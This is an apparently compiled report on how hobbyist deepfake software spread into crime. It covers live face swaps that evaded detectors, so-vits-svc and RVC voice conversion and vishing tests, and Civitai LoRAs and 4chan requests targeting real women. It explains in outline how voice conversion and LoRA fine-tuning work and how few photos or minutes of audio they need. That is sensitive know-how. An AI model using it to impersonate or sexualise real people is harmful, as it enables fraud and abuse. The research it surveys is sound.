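Ngo Minh Hieu, who founded the Vietnamese anti-scam organisation Chongluadao, helped Cox with the investigation. Chongluadao told 404 Media that scam compounds use free open-source software, programs they develop themselves and work by outside contractors. This is the most direct statement that the compounds use hobby-style tools, but it includes no tool names and no case that anyone could check.

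### Can software spot a live swap?

Haotian AI appears to have evaded at least one detector, Xception, an image-recognition network that researchers have often retrained to spot deepfakes. Charles Fross, a co-author of a June 2025 study, told Cox that Xception correctly classified about 89% of control samples but labeled nearly all the Haotian samples as genuine video.

Cox's report doesn't give the number of samples or describe the controls, so the result is hard to generalise from. It does fit a known weakness of detectors, which learn the flaws of the fakes in their training data. Firc and colleagues point out that detectors can perform worse on fakes from another program. A detector may therefore fail on Haotian's fakes because its training data is out of date.

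The Brno experiment suggests this, because its FaceFusion attacks also used inswapper. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 live sessions, split equally between genuine video, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. They used a newer detector that had not been trained on either program's output. In each session the volunteer held still, then performed random actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. The table gives the detector's *AUC*, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

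| Volunteer's action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Moving the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combining two demands | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Averaging over all the actions in a session worked best, with an AUC of 0.988 compared with 0.878 for holding still. With only six volunteers, most of the differences between single actions could be chance, but the drop in AUC when people covered part of their face while using FaceFusion stands out. The program was running with an option that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, which probably explains the drop, though the researchers did not repeat the test without it. The popular advice to have a suspected fake caller wave a hand in front of their face seems to be going out of date, as McGrew's call also suggests.

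Fakes also took longer to complete an action well enough to pass, typically 3.6 seconds with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive, compared with 3.1 for genuine volunteers. The complete system, which combined these checks, accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. A bank might tolerate that rate of false alarms when opening accounts. But a lonely person on WhatsApp has no such system and doesn't want to interrogate someone they are falling in love with.

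### Yahoo Boys and hired faces

Live swapping was also spreading among fraudsters who had no connection with Haotian. David Maimon, a Georgia State University professor who follows fraud gangs on Telegram, told the Independent that scammers had eagerly adopted the technique and taught it to one another (James, *Face-swapping*, 2025). They posted recordings of their calls to boast. One that Maimon found shows a man's real face next to the altered one as he flirts with a woman, who can see only the altered face and shows no sign of suspicion.

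Maimon said in February 2025 that live swapping had improved dramatically over the previous year and a half. By his account, the improvement began around the time roop and FaceFusion came out, but his recording doesn't show which program the man was using.

The groups James discusses include the "Yahoo Boys", Nigerian fraudsters nicknamed after the email service they once favoured. Another 404 Media report on live deepfake fraud does name two apps, Amigo and Magicam, both of which accept a photograph the user chooses. It also describes tutorials by someone called Format Boy. A Magicam representative said the company had not known of any fraudulent use and had no built-in way to detect or prevent it.

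A tutorial that names an app doesn't by itself connect the app to a particular fraud. It also doesn't show whether either app contains hobbyists' code. Cox judged Haotian AI clearly better than the tools Nigerian scammers were using, and thought that language, and sometimes price, had probably kept it from spreading further.

In Southeast Asia the work is more industrial. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation with the Associated Press, describes compounds that hold hundreds of thousands of scammers, many of them trafficked. Someone who has been beaten and made to work long shifts may not be able to charm a target on camera. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* explains that the bosses bring in specialists, called "AI models", for the video calls. These are real people whose faces are changed by software to match the profile pictures.

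One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who called herself Angel, claimed to speak four languages and asked for $7,000 a month. A year at that rate would pay for more than thirty Haotian licences, each with a custom face. Angel may not have got what she asked for, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the software for a convincing call costs less than the person who still has to charm the target.

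### Losses and famous cases

Nobody knows how much money people have lost through live face swaps, because the available figures all cover broader categories of fraud. C4ADS reports that losses to all fraud in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, puts American losses to cryptocurrency scams at $11.37 billion in 2025. Its report, *How Deepfakes Fuel Romance and Investment Fraud*, places deepfakes at the centre of the romance and investment frauds behind such losses, but the total includes scams that didn't use deepfakes.

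In testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing, Ferraro (2026) cites a narrower figure of $200 million lost to deepfake-enabled fraud in the first months of 2025. The figure comes from Resemble AI, another detection company, and covers deepfakes in general, so it includes fake voices and recorded advertisements as well as live calls.

Better record-keeping would help only partly, because many victims never find out that the face was false, and those who do usually can't name the software. Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell how much of a loss to attribute to face swapping. A pig-butchering victim may exchange messages with the scammer for months, have one video call and then send $100,000. The call may have been decisive, or the victim may have been ready to pay without it. Other AI tools contribute too. C4ADS studied software that two suppliers provided to compounds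 in Myanmar and the Philippines. The software translated messages into more than a hundred languages, replied automatically and monitored workers. Much of it ran on commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

The best-known deepfake frauds are poor evidence about live swapping. James describes a woman who paid more than £700,000 to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt, but that scammer used deepfake photographs. DuckDuckGoose lists fake Elon Musk investment schemes, one of which cost an 82-year-old American $690,000, but these need only a recorded video.

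The most often cited case took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering company Arup joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues and then transferred about $25 million to criminals. James describes it as a face-swapping call, and Firc and colleagues cite it as proof that real-time swaps are a real threat. Neither names any software or reports that anyone examined the criminals' computers.

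DeepFaceLive, FaceFusion and commercial products were all available by then, and any of them might have produced the faces. Instead of swapping faces live, the criminals could also have made deepfake videos of the executives in advance and played them in the meeting, which would work as long as the employee mostly listened. The link between the Arup fraud and hobbyists' tools is therefore a weak inference, because even the type of tool is uncertain.

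## Did singing-voice tools become tools of voice fraud?

Hobbyists built voice-conversion software to make cartoon characters and pop stars sing. The two best-known programs, so-vits-svc and RVC, can also convert ordinary speech, and security testers have shown that live voice conversion can fool employees on the telephone. But investigators haven't named either program in any known fraud case, so the link to crime is weaker for singing-voice tools than for face swappers or fan-made image models.

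### From cartoon ponies to pop stars

Fans were writing songs for artificial singers long before they could copy real singers' voices. In 2007, the Japanese company Crypton Future Media released Hatsune Miku, a singing synthesiser with a cartoon mascot. Users enter notes and lyrics, and the software sings them. Crypton hired a voice actor to record the sounds, but later fan projects often used actors' voices without asking them.

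In 2019 members of 4chan's My Little Pony board began collecting the cartoon's dialogue in what they called the Pony Preservation Project. They cut it into short clips and labelled each one with its words, the character and the emotion. Training a text-to-speech model requires this tedious work, and the fans did it without pay, much as members of MrDeepFakes prepared facesets. In March 2020 an anonymous developer called "15" opened 15.ai, a free website where visitors could type a sentence and hear a pony or a video game character say it. In January 2022 a cryptocurrency start-up, Voiceverse, admitted to passing off the site's output as its own. The site went offline later that year.

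The singing programs came out of a fan culture similar to 15.ai's, but they are not forks of it, because its developer never released the code. So-vits-svc, short for SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion, combines the two pieces of published speech research it is named after. Its developers said they had made it to let their favourite anime characters sing, and that using it on real people went against their intentions.

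The original so-vits-svc repository was deleted, according to SourcePulse's software directory entry *so-vits-svc by svc-develop-team*, which describes the surviving version as a reconstruction. The entry gives no date or reason for the deletion, so the common account that the first author withdrew the program in 2023 remains unconfirmed.

Development continued after the deletion. On 17 March 2023 one developer began a fork with live conversion and an easier interface. The release history in so-vits-svc-fork's *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion Fork* lists 18 numbered versions from the first four days. The fork also accepted models trained with the original, so fans could keep using the voices they already had. The maintainers of the reconstructed project eventually stopped work and archived it, while unconnected enthusiasts continued their own branches, according to a copy of the project's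 README on GitHub.

RVC (Retrieval-based Voice Conversion) also appeared in 2023. The pingponghomelab wiki's *Retrieval-based Voice Conversion*, a mirror of the Wikipedia article, describes RVC's fast live conversion as a significant advance over so-vits-svc.

That spring, AI song covers became a craze. Fans on the Chinese video site Bilibili used AI imitations of the Singaporean singer Stefanie Sun's voice to cover songs she had never recorded. In the West, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It went viral in April before streaming services removed it.

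The so-vits-svc fork's developers later wrote, in a README that Trendshift reproduces, that the 2023 voice-changer boom "has come to an end" and that many developers had become less active. But they still listed several versions of RVC and a live-conversion program they called "quite actively maintained".

### Whose voices did fans copy?

Feffer, Lipton and Donahue, in *DeepDrake ft. BTS-GAN and TayloRVC* (2023), counted the musicians whose voices people could copy at the height of the craze. They looked at AI Hub, a community on the chat service Discord where home producers shared models, and Uberduck, a company's website that required less technical skill. On 31 May 2023 they recorded every post in AI Hub's model channel and downloaded the details of every voice on Uberduck.

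AI Hub had models of nearly 400 musicians, and Uberduck had more than 50. AI Hub's members posted over 100 models in each of the first four weeks of May. Michael Jackson had the most models on AI Hub, with ten, and Eminem had the most on Uberduck, with five. Some musicians had several models because members used different software or wanted a particular period of the musician's career, such as early Britney Spears.

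Very popular Black American men were the most common targets on both sites. Feffer and colleagues warned that people of other backgrounds who used these voices could be engaging in digital blackface. They also questioned whether anyone should impersonate the dead. Their figures are for voice models and reveal little about how many songs people made with them, although AI Hub's channels for covers and original songs each seemed to carry hundreds of messages a day.

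Few of these models would help a fraudster, because a copy of Michael Jackson's voice is useless to someone pretending to be a pensioner's grandson or a company's finance director. The training software could help, though, because it works as well on a voice from a corporate video as on one from a pop album.

### How a program changes a voice

Voice conversion separates what a person sings or says from how their voice sounds. A *content encoder* turns each fraction of a second of audio into numbers that describe the speech sound, such as an "ah" or an "s", and discards as much information about the speaker as it can. A *pitch tracker* measures how fast the vocal cords are vibrating, which listeners hear as the note. A *decoder* then uses the speech sounds and pitch to rebuild the audio in the target's *timbre*, the quality that distinguishes two people singing the same note.

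Write C for the content encoder, P for the pitch tracker and D for the decoder. The user supplies recordings t of the target, and the program adjusts D to minimise, in simplified form,

L = |D(C(t), P(t)) − t|.

The decoder therefore practises rebuilding the target's own recordings from their content and pitch. Since the content encoder has removed most of the timbre, the decoder has to learn to put it back. To convert a recording x of somebody else, the program calculates

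y = D(C(x), P(x)).

The decoder has learned to produce only the target's voice, so its output is in that voice but keeps the words, melody and timing of the input recording. The first face-swapping program worked in much the same way, with a decoder that could draw only one person's face.

Users of the face-swapping program had to train its encoder from scratch, but speech researchers had already trained content encoders on large collections of recordings. In one method, HuBERT, a network learns by predicting hidden parts of a recording, so nobody has to transcribe the speech. Hobbyists could download a trained encoder and train only the remaining parts for each new voice. This is partly why, as Feffer and colleagues reported, a model of a singer needed only minutes of recordings and ordinary computer hardware, whereas a model that generates whole songs needed thousands of hours of music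 and specialised machines.

Content encoders aren't perfect, and traces of the original singer's timbre get through to the decoder. RVC reduces this leakage with the retrieval step that gives it its name. During training it stores the lists of numbers that describe the target's recordings. During conversion it searches this store for the entries r that most closely match the incoming sound, and gives the decoder a blend:

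z = a·r + (1 − a)·C(x),

where a is between 0 and 1. A higher a makes the result more like the target. If the target's recordings lack a particular sound, though, the closest match may be a poor one and the words can become slurred.

These formulas don't require the input to be a song. The content encoders learned from speech, which also has a melody that makes a question sound different from a statement. Singing is harder to convert because it covers a wider range of pitch and holds notes for longer, so a program that can sustain a long note without breaking up can usually handle a telephone conversation too. *SoftVC VITS Singing Voice Conversion*, a copy of so-vits-svc's documentation hosted on OpenI, says the developers replaced the part of the program that generates the final audio because the sound kept breaking up.

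Pitch control also matters on the telephone. A man's speaking voice may average 120 vibrations a second and a woman's 210. If the program multiplies every pitch value by 1.75, the man's voice moves into the woman's range while its rises and falls keep their proportions.

Text-to-speech cloning starts from typed words, and the model generates the delivery. A scammer can use it to prepare a short message in a stolen voice, but in a live conversation someone has to type each reply while the other person waits. Voice conversion lets the scammer simply talk. It preserves the scammer's hesitations and laughter, but also their accent and turns of phrase, so they still have to act like the person they are impersonating.

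### Testers on the telephone

In May 2023, shortly after the craze for covers began, the security company Recorded Future (2023) judged that voice cloning worked best for one-off clips and that fraudsters would need to plan extensively because of its limits in long live conversations. Two years later, security testers could hold such conversations using cloned voices.

*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing* (Alobera, López and Lasa, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group built a live voice changer for authorised tests. "Vishing" is phishing by telephone. The team collected a few minutes of a target's speech from public sources such as corporate blogs and social media, and removed the background noise and other speakers. They then fine-tuned an existing model on the cleaned audio. Training took a few hours, even on a laptop with a modest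 graphics card.

For a demonstration, the team cloned Siân John's voice with her consent. In tests for clients, a specialist in telephone deception studied how the person being impersonated spoke, learned the company's procedures and prepared a story before calling. The testers also made the call appear to come from that person's number. They obtained confidential information and persuaded employees to reset passwords and change email addresses. Alobera and colleagues say they did this in many assignments and that nobody could reasonably expect the victims to notice. They do not report how many calls they made or how many failed, so their success rate is unknown. NCC Group also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells these tests.

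The system they describe closely resembles a hobby singing program. It has a network that separates what is said from the speaker's identity, a pitch tracker, a model that rebuilds the speech, and a final stage that generates the audio. The pitch tracker, RMVPE, can follow a voice over background music. SourcePulse lists it among the pitch trackers that so-vits-svc supports.

RMVPE is therefore a shared component, but its presence doesn't show that NCC Group used hobbyists' software, because it came from published research and the testers and hobbyists could have adopted it separately. Alobera and colleagues never name RVC or so-vits-svc, and they withheld some details to avoid helping criminals. The tests show that this kind of technology works against real organisations, but they were not crimes and don't show which programs criminals use.

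Criminals seem to have been slower to use real-time voice impersonation. *Here's how deepfake vishing attacks work* (2025) quotes the security company Group-IB as saying that open-source projects and commercial services had demonstrated it, but its use in attacks "remains limited".

### The search for a traced crime

The most promising lead is a romance fraud in Taiwan. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people, including the married couple accused of running the operation. *57 indicted in NT$900m AI romance scam* (Wu and Chiu, 2026) reports that the operation allegedly took more than NT$900 million (about $28 million) from over 20,000 people. Prosecutors say a software engineer working for the group trained a voice changer on the voices of 22 female employees. Investigators seized 67 computers containing deepfake software.

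In *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, an article for the detection company DuckDuckGoose, Bhatia argues that the program must have been a voice converter. News reports consistently call it a voice changer, and staff used it to pose as young women in live conversations. Bhatia's inference is reasonable, and it would make the program the same kind of technology as RVC.

Police say the engineer built the voice changer from an "open-source template", according to *AI變聲詐團騙9億* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday. They don't name the template, which could have been RVC or so-vits-svc but could also have been code from a university or a company. Prosecutors believe the operation began in 2022, before the hobby boom, though the reports don't give a date for the voice changer itself. The connection to hobbyists is therefore inferred. Investigators could settle the question by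 publishing what was on the seized computers.

The case also shows that a fraudster doesn't need to copy the voice of anyone the victim knows. The women on the calls did not exist, so the usual advice to hang up and ring the real person would not have helped. Bhatia points out that there was also no genuine recording to compare with the call. A detector would have to recognise converted speech from the call alone, which is difficult. Bhatia cites a 2026 benchmark of eight detectors in which the best had an *equal error rate* of 29%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that when it was set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it missed 29% of fakes and wrongly flagged 29% of genuine recordings.

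A Chinese case fits the popular idea of voice fraud more closely. Huxiu's *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (2026), an article on AI-assisted romance scams, recounts a case that China's Supreme People's Court described in February 2026. An accomplice visited elderly people who lived alone and made a call from inside their homes. A criminal abroad then used AI to imitate a grandson's voice. Three victims lost a total of 60,000 yuan. The article doesn't name the program or make clear whether the criminal spoke through a voice converter or played speech generated from text, so any connection with a singing tool would be a guess.

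A Chinese news report, 齐鲁壹点's *个人声线被训练成AI语音包明码倒卖，央媒：莫让AI“偷声”击穿社会信任* (2026), describes people openly reselling AI "voice packs" trained on private individuals' voices. It says software can now copy a voice from a little over ten seconds of audio and make it say anything. TechNews' *5 秒音檔就能「偷走你的聲音」，美中同步爆發 AI 變聲詐騙潮* (2026), a Taiwanese report on scams in the United States and China, says about five seconds is enough.

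Such short samples suggest that scammers used cloning models that take a brief recording as input, much as a one-shot face swap takes a photograph. The 2023 singing programs learned each new voice from minutes of recordings, and a scammer who needs only a short cry for help has little reason to train one when a cloning model is available. Commercial services also offer this kind of cloning, and one was used to make the best-known political voice fake, the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden.

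Other evidence is more general and does not identify a crime. Google Cloud describes a wave of open-source projects that made voice synthesis available to more people and could make telephone scams more convincing. Researchers who develop detectors have tested them on speech converted with RVC, which suggests that they consider it a realistic threat. News reports rarely name the program a fraudster used, so court records may still contain a documented link.

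### What official figures count

Official figures for voice-clone fraud alone are hard to find. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security announced that police had solved more than 300 AI fraud cases, all of which involved face-swapping, according to Huxiu. The cases involved over 500 million yuan in total, and the largest involved 20 million. The count covers only solved cases, so a rise could reflect better policing as well as more crime. In the United States, TechNews reports that the FBI now counts fraud complaints connected with AI, but this category is much broader than voice cloning.

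In August 2023, while covers were still popular, a rumour spread in Taiwan that fraudsters were recording people during fake telephone surveys and cloning their voices to deceive their families. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【事實釐清】網傳影片「不法份子可假借問卷調查與受話人通話」* (2023) found that the technique was feasible but that Taiwanese police had received no reports of it. The police had probably not missed a large wave of such fraud, but a few victims may not have realised that the voice was artificial.

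People may also blame voice cloning for calls that didn't use it. Fraudsters were impersonating grandchildren long before AI, relying on tears, a bad phone line and a frightened listener. A victim who says the caller sounded exactly like their grandson may have heard a clone or a good actor. Unless someone recorded the call or police recovered the software, an official record can't reliably show which it was. Even a perfect count of cloned voices would not show whether the software came from hobbyists, a company or a laboratory.

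### Harassment of voice actors

Voice cloning harmed voice actors sooner and more directly than it harmed fraud victims. Their voices are unusually easy to clone because games and cartoons contain hours of their clear, expressive speech, which fans have often already extracted and labelled.

In July 2023 Erica Lindbeck, who voiced Futaba in the English version of the game *Persona 5*, objected to a video that used AI to make her character sing a song by the comedian Bo Burnham. Other users abused her for complaining, and she deactivated her Twitter account. A singing-voice converter is the obvious way to make such a video, so it is plausible that a hobby tool was used. The abuse was ordinary online harassment. The tool was used to put her voice in a performance she had not agreed to, which many fans regarded as a harmless tribute.

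Other incidents probably involved different tools. In February 2023, Motherboard reported that harassers had posted clips on Twitter in which cloned voices of game actors read out the actors' home addresses. At least one post credited ElevenLabs, a commercial text-to-speech service. That summer, actors also protested about pornographic modifications of the game *Skyrim* that used clones of their voices. People who modify games could make characters speak new lines with xVASynth, a free hobbyist program, but they also used commercial services. Like 15.ai, xVASynth was built mainly to turn typed text into speech, and it does not derive from the singing programs.

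## How did fan-made image models come to target real people?

In August 2022, the research group CompVis and two companies, Runway and Stability AI, released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Anyone could download its weights. Fans soon wanted to keep a character consistent across images, copy the look of particular anime series, and make erotica to their own taste. To do this, they fine-tuned the model on small sets of pictures, and the same training worked just as well on photographs of a real person.

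### What fans wanted

Fans shared their models on Civitai, a site that opened in November 2022 and had about three million registered users two years later. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers the public records of more than 230,000 models there. About 30% were tagged "anime" and 29% "woman". The busiest cluster of tags connected characters with franchises such as Dragon Ball, One Piece and Gundam.

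Civitai also let users offer payments, called bounties, for things they couldn't make themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for a LoRA add-on rather than a finished picture, and the average payment was about six dollars. Adult material, a category that includes graphic violence as well as sex, made up 48% of the requests, and fictional characters made up 30%.

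Only 323 bounties, about 7%, targeted real people, but 289 of those targeted women. Of the 323, 24 were openly for adult material. Civitai allowed only inoffensive pictures of real people, so some requesters may not have said what they wanted. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the man who had posted it replied that the woman in his example pictures was his wife, which nobody on the site could check.

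### Teaching a model one subject

Stable Diffusion learned to draw by repairing damaged pictures. In training, a computer adds random noise n to a picture x, and the model G tries to recover the original with the help of a caption c. In simplified form, the error to reduce is

L = |G(x + n, c) − x|².

To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description.

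A text description can specify a kind of thing but seldom one individual. An image model given a detailed description of someone's yellow alarm clock will produce a different yellow clock each time. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Google Research and Boston University, addressed this problem by training a model further on three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog. Each photograph's caption combined a rare word with an ordinary noun, written here as "a [V] dog", and the training tied the rare word to that dog.

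Training on so few pictures can make a model forget what other dogs look like. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues added a second term:

L = |G(x + n, c) − x|² + λ|G(x′ + n′, c′) − x′|².

Here x′ is a picture of an ordinary dog that the model generated before the extra training, c′ is the caption "a dog", and λ sets the weight of the second term. The model therefore trains on dogs in general while it learns the new one.

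The ordinary noun strongly affected how closely the new pictures resembled the real subject. In a test with five subjects, Ruiz and colleagues scored the resemblance at 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. A backpack labelled a "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. A few photographs are enough because the model fills in everything else from its earlier training on that kind of thing. After training on four frontal photographs of a cat, it could draw the same cat from behind.

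### Two thin matrices

DreamBooth worked best when it adjusted every layer of the model, so each new subject required another full-sized file. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presented a method that avoided this, developed at Microsoft for language models. Others later adapted it to image models.

Each layer of a model multiplies a list of incoming numbers, v, by a large table of weights, the matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds its correction, the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer's output becomes

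h = Wv + BAv.

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it has 589,824 entries. With a *rank* of 8, meaning that A has eight rows and B has eight columns, the two thin matrices have 12,288 entries in total, about 2% as many.

The product BA is also a 768-by-768 matrix, but it can make only eight independent adjustments to the output. Each of A's eight rows responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers, and the matching column of B determines how the output changes when that pattern appears. Eight adjustments are too few to reproduce everything in W, but Hu and colleagues hypothesized that they could be enough to adapt a trained model to a new task, because adapting a model requires a much simpler change than training it from scratch.

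B starts as all zeros, so the add-on changes nothing at first. After training, a user can add BA to W, subtract it again and add a different one. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3, a 350-gigabyte language model, would take up 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred add-ons would take up about 354 gigabytes. Fans could therefore use one copy of Stable Diffusion for a whole cast of characters, each stored in its own small file.

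### From a cartoon to a neighbour

These formulas apply to any picture and have no term for whether its subject exists or has consented. Training lowers the error by adjusting A and B until the model draws the subject correctly. The calculation is the same whether x is a drawing of a cartoon heroine or a photograph of the woman next door, and the captions differ by only a few words.

A real person may be an easier subject than an unusual cartoon. Ruiz and colleagues found that models learned common subjects, such as dogs and cats, more easily than rare ones. Image models have learned from vast numbers of photographs of people, which also explains why a LoRA can show someone in a pose or setting that appears in none of their photographs.

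Fine-tuning also needed far fewer pictures than the thousands that went into an early face swap. Some uploaders reported using about 200 images of a person, but many said 20 were enough, and it is common to have 20 clear photographs on a public social media page. According to one online tutorial, a home computer could produce results in 15 minutes.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

The first model tagged "Celebrity" appeared on Civitai in the month the site opened. Uploaders used the tag almost exclusively for realistic models of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected the records of every model with the tag and counted 34,439, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times by the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open model, and reached almost 2,400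 in December.

Half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one model, while one had posted 975. Visitors could tip them in the site's currency, but the tips totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, so money from the site can't have been much of a motive. Some makers may have taken private commissions.

The tag doesn't reliably show who the models depict, so Hawkins and colleagues also checked a second, overlapping collection by hand. It contained 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with very few downloads. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, 2,008 of them (96%) women. The often-quoted 96% therefore applies to these 2,083 models, not to all 35,000. Among the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

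Models of real people made up 29% of the Flux collection, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion collection. Almost all of them were on Civitai.

The hundred most popular models mostly depicted actresses and musicians, but the full collection also included people who were far less famous. More than 1,100 models had tags referring to Instagram, and Hawkins and colleagues describe one target who had fewer than 10,000 followers there. They don't report how many other targets had so few followers.

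Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because one person might download fifty files and never open them, while another might use a single file to make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't establish how realistic or sexual the results would be. Nearly 5,000 models were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but uploaders had a reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people. At the time, the site did not prohibit models that could produce such pictures. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) records Civitai's decision in May 2025 to remove all models of real people.

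The study also couldn't cover models that people kept to themselves. Someone who shares a LoRA of a film star gets downloads and praise from other fans, but someone who makes one of a classmate has almost no audience for it and good reason to hide it. A count of public models will therefore miss many of the private people whom users target.

### What anime culture passed on

Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 add-ons that Civitai's records flagged as imitating a real person, about 15% of all add-ons on the site. Their count is close to Hawkins and colleagues' and covers much the same files, so the two shouldn't be added together. After merging models of the same person, Wagner and Cetinic had 16,078 names. Actors were the largest group in every leading country except Japan, where voice actors were unusually prominent. Among women, adult performers were the second-largest group.

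Wagner and Cetinic also traced how habits from anime fandom spread to models of real people. Training a LoRA requires a caption for every picture, and most fans use a program to write them. The most popular captioning programs take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime picture board whose users label images in minute detail. Its labels include many sexual terms and comparatively few for nature or art history.

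Wagner and Cetinic could examine the training captions for about 11,000 popular models. More than 70% had Danbooru-style captions, and only 14% matched the main alternative, captions written in ordinary sentences. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one label from Danbooru's "sex" category. Danbooru labels also appeared in 42.6% of the models of real people, which means many makers were describing photographs of real women with words that fans had devised for cartoons.

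An experiment by Wagner and Cetinic suggests how the scene's tastes affected its models. They prompted the ten most downloaded full models on Civitai with the single word "woman" or "man". The models mostly depicted women nude and often depicted men in professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models also depicted the sexes differently, but less starkly. Some of the ten were built for erotica or anime, so the result reflects what users chose to download as well as what general-purpose models had learned.

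The same study covered more than 40 million pictures that users had posted on Civitai. The share rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That 80% includes more than pornography, because the next level up covers revealing clothes and violence. In a sample of about 40,000 pictures, a classifier detected more than six female figures for every male one. Its age estimates averaged just under 24 for the women and 31 for the men. The pictures show invented characters as well as real people, so these numbers indicate the community's tastes but don't measure abuse.

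### From film stars to acquaintances

Requests on 4chan show the private targets missing from Civitai. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from a board where users post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual fake from it. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos and 16,876 requests. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

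| | Celebrities | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Fake videos | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Requests | 25.2% | 74.8% |

Cui and colleagues contrast the overall figure for non-celebrities, 55.8%, with 4.7% in earlier research, and conclude that abusers have moved from public figures to people they know. The change is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. Earlier studies examined places such as MrDeepFakes, which officially banned private targets, and public model collections, where makers publish whatever will attract an audience. The 4chan board has no such rule, and its users name the people they want to see. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the AI classifier that sorted the targets was right on 88% of a test set.

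The board relies on unpaid help, as other hobbyist communities do. Regulars call the people who fulfil requests "wizards". Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes and had together made about a fifth of the total. Seventeen of them also advised others on hardware or on training LoRAs. Recognition seemed to motivate some, while others used their free work to advertise paid commissions elsewhere. Some asked requesters for the woman's name and how they knew her, which links the fake to a real identity and makes it more dangerous to her.

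To find out which models the wizards had used, Cui and colleagues ran the fakes through a commercial detector that estimates an image's source. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, 15.3% to Flux, and most of the videos to an open video model called Wan. Links in the threads led to 864 sexual LoRAs of specific people, nearly all female celebrities. The detector's estimates and the links are stronger evidence than dates alone, but nobody examined the makers' computers to confirm which models they used.

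The results also suggest that LoRAs are used less for images of ordinary people than for images of celebrities. The detector attributed 36.4% of the celebrity images to SDXL, the version of Stable Diffusion with the most shared LoRAs, but only 18.2% of the images of other people. Makers can find ready-made LoRAs of celebrities, but for everyone else they seem to rely more on tools that alter or animate a single photograph. LoRA made it possible to train a model of an acquaintance at home, but by 2026 an abuser seldom needed to, because these tools require no training on the person.

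### Do fan models power nudifier services?

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) audited 20 *nudifiers*, websites that sell fake nudes made from ordinary photographs. The sites require no skill to use, and Cui and colleagues, citing the audit, report prices as low as six cents an image. In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Lakatos (2023) found that 34 providers had drawn more than 24 million visitors in one month.

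The providers are businesses rather than fans. According to *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, a small number of connected operators often run the websites, with shared hosting and branding. ISD also found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudifiers aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

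Several researchers believe that these businesses run on open image models. *Understanding nudify apps* (2025), by the child-protection organisation ICMEC Australia, says that most of them rely on open-source models. According to Fortune (2023), Graphika noted that nudifiers became popular as companies released free, open diffusion models that produced much more realistic pictures. Open models also suit these businesses because an operator with its own copy pays no licence fee and has no supplier who can cut it off.

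None of this identifies the model behind a particular service. Ding and Suresh linked the nudifying programs they counted to older code, and treated Stable Diffusion as a separate, more recent source of abuse. The 4chan study doesn't identify the services' models either, because Cui and colleagues left altered photographs, the kind of picture nudifiers sell, out of their attribution. Detectors often mistake such photographs for genuine ones.

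Fans certainly made models for this purpose. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's data had "nudify" in its name. This shows that hobbyists built and wanted such tools, but not that any paid nudifying service adopted them. That link is inferred. It is quite likely for services that appeared after 2022, and investigators could confirm it by examining a seized server.

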